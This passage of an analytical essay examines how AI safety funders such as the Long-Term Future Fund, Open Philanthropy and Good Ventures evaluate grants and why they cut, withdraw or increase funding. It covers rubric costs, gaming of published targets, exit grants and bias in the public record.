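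A $600,000 rubric would pay for itself if it made the other $99.4 million in grants 0.6% more valuable. The rubric might cost much less. Elsewhere in the same essay, Green-Lowe guessed that a hired analyst could write criteria and run one grant round in three months for about $50,000.

Grantmakers' time may be a bigger constraint than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, predicts that a new grantmaker will direct more than $30 million in the first year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is $15,000 an hour, so a week spent on a rubric would delay about $600,000 in grants. This may overstate the problem, because the post was meant to attract applicants and delayed grants can still be made later. Still, scoring every application on a dozen criteria would take a lot of grantmakers' time, and it makes more sense for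 a $3 million renewal than for a $30,000 stipend.

### Gaming the targets

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that advocates would game any published target. If a funder rewarded meetings, groups would schedule many with junior aides who had no influence. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are rewarded for improving it.

Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until cheating was harder than doing the work. He pointed out that restaurants know what is on a food inspector's checklist, and the easiest way to pass is to have a clean kitchen. But an inspector can see whether a kitchen is clean, and cleanliness is part of what makes food safe. The quality of a private meeting can be judged only by someone who was there or who can speak frankly with the aide, so the rubric's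 score would depend mostly on that person's opinion.

His argument about the size of the incentive was stronger. A group applying for $1 million probably won't spend months deceiving a funder that uses a five-page rubric and can overrule the score. Keeping the criteria secret doesn't prevent gaming, because applicants who don't know them will try to please the grantmaker personally, which is easier for those who already know the grantmaker.

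An LTFF manager defended the lack of shared criteria on other grounds. The fund had deliberately chosen managers with different principles, so that a project one overlooked might appeal to another. Green-Lowe suggested that each manager could publish their own criteria, which seems like a good way to preserve the variety and help applicants. The LTFF manager also claimed that no functional fund has formal grantmaking criteria, but HomeBase's competitions and the foundation rubrics that Green-Lowe cited appear to contradict this.

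Green-Lowe credited the funders with publishing some guidance, including Open Philanthropy's six criteria. He objected that the criteria had no weights and that the rejection email didn't go through them. He found nothing in it about CAIP's strategic judgment, its handling of risks or the scale of its request. This shows how little Open Philanthropy told CAIP, but its staff may have discussed all six criteria at length and left most of that out of the email.

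A rubric might not have saved CAIP. One based on activity would probably have rated it highly, since few groups of its size could match its 406 meetings, but one that gave most of its points to political skill and a stable team would probably have led to the same refusal. The score would have helped CAIP decide what to do next, but it would not have shown that the funder was right.

Informal methods had also worked in CAIP's favour. Green-Lowe recalled that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He spent about 80 hours finding a new employee, but only about one hour raising the money to pay that person for a year. Encouraged by the donors' enthusiasm, he built up the team, and by May 2025 CAIP needed $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 in the bank. More than anyone else, these early donors should have told CAIP what results they expected, because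 Green-Lowe was hiring people with their money.

They could have done so without a points system. A donor in early 2024 might have written that it would renew its support if two congressional offices confirmed, in confidence, that they had changed a bill because of CAIP, and if the senior staff were still there a year later. A grantee would also find it much harder to fake a committee aide's answer on the telephone than to inflate its count of meetings. Open Philanthropy already recorded predictions about many of its grants, and sharing a few of them with the grantee would take almost no effort. Green-Lowe thought there was a good chance he would have turned down the job had he known in 2023 what donors expected.

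## When funding was cut or moved, and whether evaluation was the cause

A grantee may lose its funding because it did poor work, because the funder changed its strategy, because the donor behind the funder dislikes the subject, because money ran short, or because tax law limits what the funder can pay for. Several of these can apply at once. When Open Philanthropy refused to fund the Center for AI Policy, for example, it mentioned both doubts about the center's political skills and the scarcity of 501(c)(4) money.

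### Telling the causes apart

Evaluation caused a cut if the funder would have kept paying had it rated the grantee's work more highly. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but different causes should leave different evidence. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical institute, asks to renew its $600,000-a-year grant and gets no further funding.

| Possible cause | What an outsider would expect to see |
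|---|---|
| Poor results | Similar institutes keep their grants, and the funder's notes from before the decision record missed goals |
| Changed strategy | Other institutes working on accident reporting lose their grants too, including successful ones |
| Donor's preference | The funder's staff still recommend Larkfield, perhaps to a different donor |
| Shortage of money | The funder drops its lowest-ranked grants on every subject and restores some when donations recover |
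| Legal or tax limits | Larkfield loses its money for lobbying but can still get money for research |

The most useful evidence is usually about other grantees. If Larkfield is the only one of five similar institutes to lose its grant, its own work is probably the reason. If all five lose their grants in the same month, they are unlikely to have all got worse at once. The funder's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a funder can choose a reason that offends nobody.

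A shortage of money and an evaluation can also cause a cut together. If the LTFF's managers had given Larkfield an average score of 2.7, it would have qualified for a grant in June 2023, when the threshold was 2.5, but not in August, when the threshold was 2.9. Larkfield would have lost the grant because the shortage had raised the threshold, but it would have kept the grant if a better record had raised its score to 3.

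### The LTFF's shortage in 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, and to 2.9 in July 2023. The fund estimated that the first increase would have ruled out 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. In mid-2023 it also put on hold the lowest-scoring grants above its threshold, about 40% of them.

The Long-Term Future Fund had just under $1 million in reserve in early July, about one month's spending. It was receiving 90 applications a month, up from 69 in 2022. In *EA Funds organisational update*, EA Funds manager calebp attributed falling donations partly to the poor performance of cryptocurrencies and technology shares. He expected the public to give the fund about $120,000 a month, while it could make good use of $1 million.

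Open Philanthropy had meanwhile replaced its fixed grant to the fund with an offer to add $2 to every $1 that others donated over six months, up to $3.5 million. With the expected donations, this would have brought the fund $360,000 a month and left $640,000 of worthwhile projects unfunded.

The stated reason for the new arrangement was to make the fund more independent. Its chair and the chair of its sister fund for effective altruism projects both worked at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy warned donors not to read the offer as a strong endorsement, but added that the funds seemed to have reasonable processes and had supported projects it thought valuable. Open Philanthropy probably would not have offered the LTFF another $3.5 million if it had concluded that the fund's grants were failing.

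By 21 December, donors had used up the LTFF's matching offer. They must have given at least $1.75 million in about four months, more than three times what the manager had expected. Donors to the sister fund, which had the same offer, had used only $1.3 million of it. So the matching money alone doesn't explain the LTFF's success, though donors may have cared more about its subject than its record.

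The recovery was gradual. In November 2023, after many people had donated, the Long-Term Future Fund was still turning down promising applications for lack of money.

The fund published fictional but representative examples of grants it could afford at different budgets. Even with $1 million for six months, it might have paid a technology policy consultant $50,000 to advise an American think tank on a new division for existential risk. A $2,500 paper on how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety appeared only in the $5 million list, which matched the 2.5 threshold. At a threshold of 2.9, the fund would still have paid for the consultant but might not have paid for the paper.

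One applicant, a computer science graduate, had received an earlier grant to learn about AI safety, "without substantial results", and wanted $85,000 to move into a more theoretical area. The fund would probably have accepted this application at a threshold of 2.0 but not at 2.5. The weak result may have lowered the score, but it would have led to a rejection only once money was short.

Applicants could not easily tell a good project on hold from a bad one that nobody had bothered to reject. One who applied in April had still heard nothing after about four months, despite sending two emails. A manager apologised for the delay.

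### Two exit grants without reasons

An exit grant is a last grant that gives a grantee time to find other funders. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave one to the Center for AI Safety, which does research, field-building and advocacy to reduce existential risks from AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023), the $1,866,559 would cover about a year of operations. The notice gives no reason for ending its support.

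The decision is surprising because Open Philanthropy had given the center large sums shortly before. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records $5,160,000 in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records $1,433,000 in February 2023 for philosophers studying AI safety, a workshop and competition prizes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists another $4,025,729 in April 2023. These three grants total about $10.6 million, and the exit grant came six months after the last of them.

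Six months is very little time to learn that a group's research or advocacy has failed. Open Philanthropy usually spoke to grantees about twice a year, so it may have had only one ordinary check-in with the center between the April grant and the exit grant. Staff could still have learned something serious about the center's management or plans, but if they had thought its work was harmful, they would have had little reason to fund another year of it.

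A general shortage of money is also unlikely. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) describes how it revised its priorities and so expanded its work on catastrophic risks. An expanding funder may still stop funding particular grantees, either because its strategy has changed or because it thinks they can now raise money elsewhere.

The center's growing interest in advocacy is another possible explanation. The 2022 notice describes the center's work as technical research and field-building, while the April and October 2023 notices add advocacy. Advocacy can expose a donor to legal limits and political trouble. But Open Philanthropy already described the center as an advocacy group when it gave the $4 million in April, so this explanation works only if something else had changed by October.

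Good Ventures announced that it was withdrawing from some areas eight months after the exit grant. Its leaders may have raised objections privately before then, but no published evidence connects the two decisions.

Longterm Wiki's online database entry *Grant to Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* lists a later grant of $289,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF's 2025 round. The grant is weak evidence of the center's quality, because one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to win SFF funding. But it does suggest that Open Philanthropy's departure did not drive away every other funder.

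The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy group, also received an exit grant. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* gives the amount as $423,500 and says the grant followed support in June 2023 for policy research and advocacy on AI safety. The reason for the exit is unclear. The group's politics may have played a part, since Good Ventures later turned out to be reluctant to fund some right-of-centre advocacy, but Open Philanthropy must have known about those politics when it made the 2023 grant. The group may also have produced less than staff hoped, or staff may have wanted other donors to take over.

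To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need a memo written before each decision or a list of other groups that received exit grants at the same time. If several groups with strong results received these grants in the same quarter, a change of strategy would be much more likely.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies in which they felt "more bought in". It told readers that the decision to stop funding the affected grantees was "not reflective of the value of their work". It added that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

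The announcement did not name the areas, but people in the affected fields mentioned research on insects, wild animals and the possible moral status of AI systems. The effect on AI policy became clearer around the end of 2024, when a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The boundary was fuzzy, and Good Ventures still funded plenty of work that involved talking to Republicans.

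Open Philanthropy's staff continued to recommend right-of-centre policy projects to other donors. The team member reported that Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from these donors to groups working on catastrophic risks in the past year, including some groups that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. This is consistent with the donor's preference having caused the cuts, because the staff still thought those groups were worth funding.

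It is much less clear how many AI policy groups found full replacement funding. The team member did not name the groups or say how much each received. Open Philanthropy explained in its call for proposals that each of the other donors gave far less to AI risk than it did, and that they were usually interested in only a narrow range of its recommendations. A grantee that interested none of them could lose its funding even if the staff rated it highly.

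Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had this problem with its work on animals. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fund the organisation's insect welfare research through 2026, but some of the organisation's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure replacement funding.

A critic of Open Philanthropy argued that the donor's reluctance would discourage people from starting right-of-centre AI policy groups. The team member replied that money was available for such groups, perhaps tens of millions of dollars, but there weren't enough good projects. Both could be right, because if potential founders hear that the largest donor will not support them, some will choose other careers, and grantmakers will then see too few good applications.

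Evaluation played an unusual part in the withdrawal. In an online discussion of the announcement, Moskovitz wrote that he had first tried to deal with individual grants that troubled him, but his impressions when a grant was made did not predict well enough which ones would lead to outcomes he disagreed with. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave the choice to its staff. So he and his colleagues withdrew from whole areas, choosing those where they had less conviction and expected more trouble.

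His concerns went beyond impact to include stress, political retaliation, damage to other causes and the time needed to defend a grant. But if he had trusted someone's assessments of individual grants, he might have been able to cut only the grants that worried him. Some groups may therefore have lost money because evaluation was too weak to distinguish them from similar groups, even though nobody had judged their work to be poor.

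The withdrawal also affected areas that Good Ventures kept funding. Open Philanthropy's chief executive wrote that staff would apply a higher bar to grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. An AI policy group could therefore have been denied a renewal because its work was complicated to explain to a donor, and a standard rejection would probably have led it to blame its results.

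In October 2025 he reported that Good Ventures was open to a wider range of recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy, case by case, and to work on the moral status of AI systems. He did not think the change was very large, because Open Philanthropy was already working with more donors. The partial return supports the view that Good Ventures had left because of its preferences. If it had left because the groups performed badly, one would expect its return to come with some mention of better results.

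### Increases and the new approach of 2026

A larger grant doesn't necessarily mean the grantee succeeded, just as a smaller one doesn't necessarily mean it failed. Some increases come from a change in the funder's strategy, as when Open Philanthropy revised its priorities and expanded its work on catastrophic risks. Others come from new money. Berger wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted in 2024, and that Open Philanthropy had found "a surprising degree of early success" in working with other funders.

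To find out whether a grantee's results earned it more money, one would have to compare the change in its grant with changes in the rest of the funder's portfolio. If Larkfield's grant rises by 50% while the funder's AI governance budget doubles, Larkfield's share of that budget has fallen by a quarter. The funder may think less of Larkfield than before, even though the larger grant looks like a reward.

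Coefficient Giving can top up a grant early because of good results, but the public notices don't show whether that is why it increased GovAI's 2023 grant twice.

Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals in January 2026 and moved staff time towards finding and filling gaps itself. It said it still expected its overall giving to AI governance to grow that year and was excited about the projects the call had already funded. It also expected to open more calls, but didn't say when. These statements suggest that it closed the call because of a change of strategy and a shortage of staff time, and they give no sign that anyone was disappointed with the funded projects.

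The change probably matters most to newcomers. The call had advised earlier grantees to contact the person who managed their last grant, so they already had another route to funding. A new group without contacts now depends on a grantmaker noticing it or looking for its kind of work. If fewer unknown groups receive money in 2026, that will be weak evidence about the quality of their ideas.

Looking for gaps involves a different kind of evaluation. A grantmaker might ask why nobody is preparing officials for a particular kind of AI accident, rather than which of 50 applicants is best, and then persuade someone to start a project. This could fund more valuable work than any applicant had proposed. It also makes the grantmaker partly responsible for the idea, which may make it harder to admit later that it was wrong.

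In the closest known example of results reducing support for AI governance work, the LTFF manager lost interest in "speculative advocacy" grants. This concerns future grants, and the manager did not identify anyone who lost a renewal. The best-documented case of a funder declining to renew a grant because of its results is Open Philanthropy's decision on the Haitian farm-work programme, which was unrelated to AI.

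| Case | Stated cause | Main evidence | Likely cause and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF puts grants on hold and raises its threshold, 2023 | Shortage of money | Low reserves, falling donations and more applications | Shortage: high; scores decided which projects lost out |
| Open Philanthropy replaces its fixed LTFF grant with matching, 2023 | Independence | Shared staff; $3.5 million still on offer | Strategy: fairly high |
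| Exit grant to the Center for AI Safety, 2023 | None | Three large grants in the preceding year | Unknown |
| Exit grant to the Foundation for American Innovation | None | Earlier support in June 2023 | Unknown |
| Good Ventures leaves some areas, 2024 | Leaders' limited time and interest | Staff kept recommending some affected groups; partial return in 2025 | Donor's preference: high overall, low for any one AI policy group |
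| LTFF manager loses interest in speculative advocacy | Few successes | The manager's own account of progress reports | Poor results: moderate |
| GovAI's 2023 grant rises twice, 2024 | None | General policy of topping up successful grants | Good results: low |
| Coefficient Giving closes its open call, 2026 | Staff time needed elsewhere | Total giving expected to grow | Strategy: high |

### Why the record is biased

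The table lists no AI governance grantee that lost a renewal because its funder publicly judged its results to be poor. Such cases may still have happened, because Coefficient Giving's public grant pages show only grants it has made, not renewals it refused. Unless the last grant is labeled an "exit grant", outsiders can't tell whether the grantee was refused, found a better donor, finished its project or never asked for more.

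Grantees also have good reasons to stay quiet. If Larkfield announced that its largest funder had left over poor results, other donors might leave too, and congressional aides might take its drafts less seriously. It could instead say the funder's priorities had changed, which is often true and hard to disprove. The Center for AI Policy published its rejection emails only after it had run out of money and had much less to lose.

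Funders seldom say that a grantee failed, because doing so could hurt the grantee. They can cite a shortage of money or a new strategy without embarrassing anyone, and citing a shortage can also help a fund raise donations, as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was trying to do in 2023. The LTFF's explanation that it was short of money is believable mainly because its reserves, funding thresholds and later donations support it.

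When funders don't explain their refusals, people also guess at the reasons. The member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that most of the guesses they had seen about its refusals were wrong, and that staff often turned down work they thought was good because another funder suited it better or because they had other priorities that quarter. This suggests that a refusal is not always a judgment on the quality of the work. But the account comes from the funder and includes no figures, so outsiders can't check how often poor work was the reason.

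The public cases could be a misleading guide to how often funders cut grants because of poor results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 AI governance grantees lose their funding over several years, 10 because of poor results and 10 for other reasons. Suppose also that the true reason becomes public in 5% of the cases involving poor results and in half of the others. On average, the public would hear of about five cuts made for other reasons, and there would be a 60% chance that it heard of none made because of poor results.

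Funders could correct much of this without naming anyone. Coefficient Giving could report, over three years, how many AI governance grantees asked for a renewal, how many it refused, and how many of those it would have renewed if their results had been better. Staff would have to record that judgment when they made each decision, because a year later they could easily misremember a refusal over poor results as a change of strategy.
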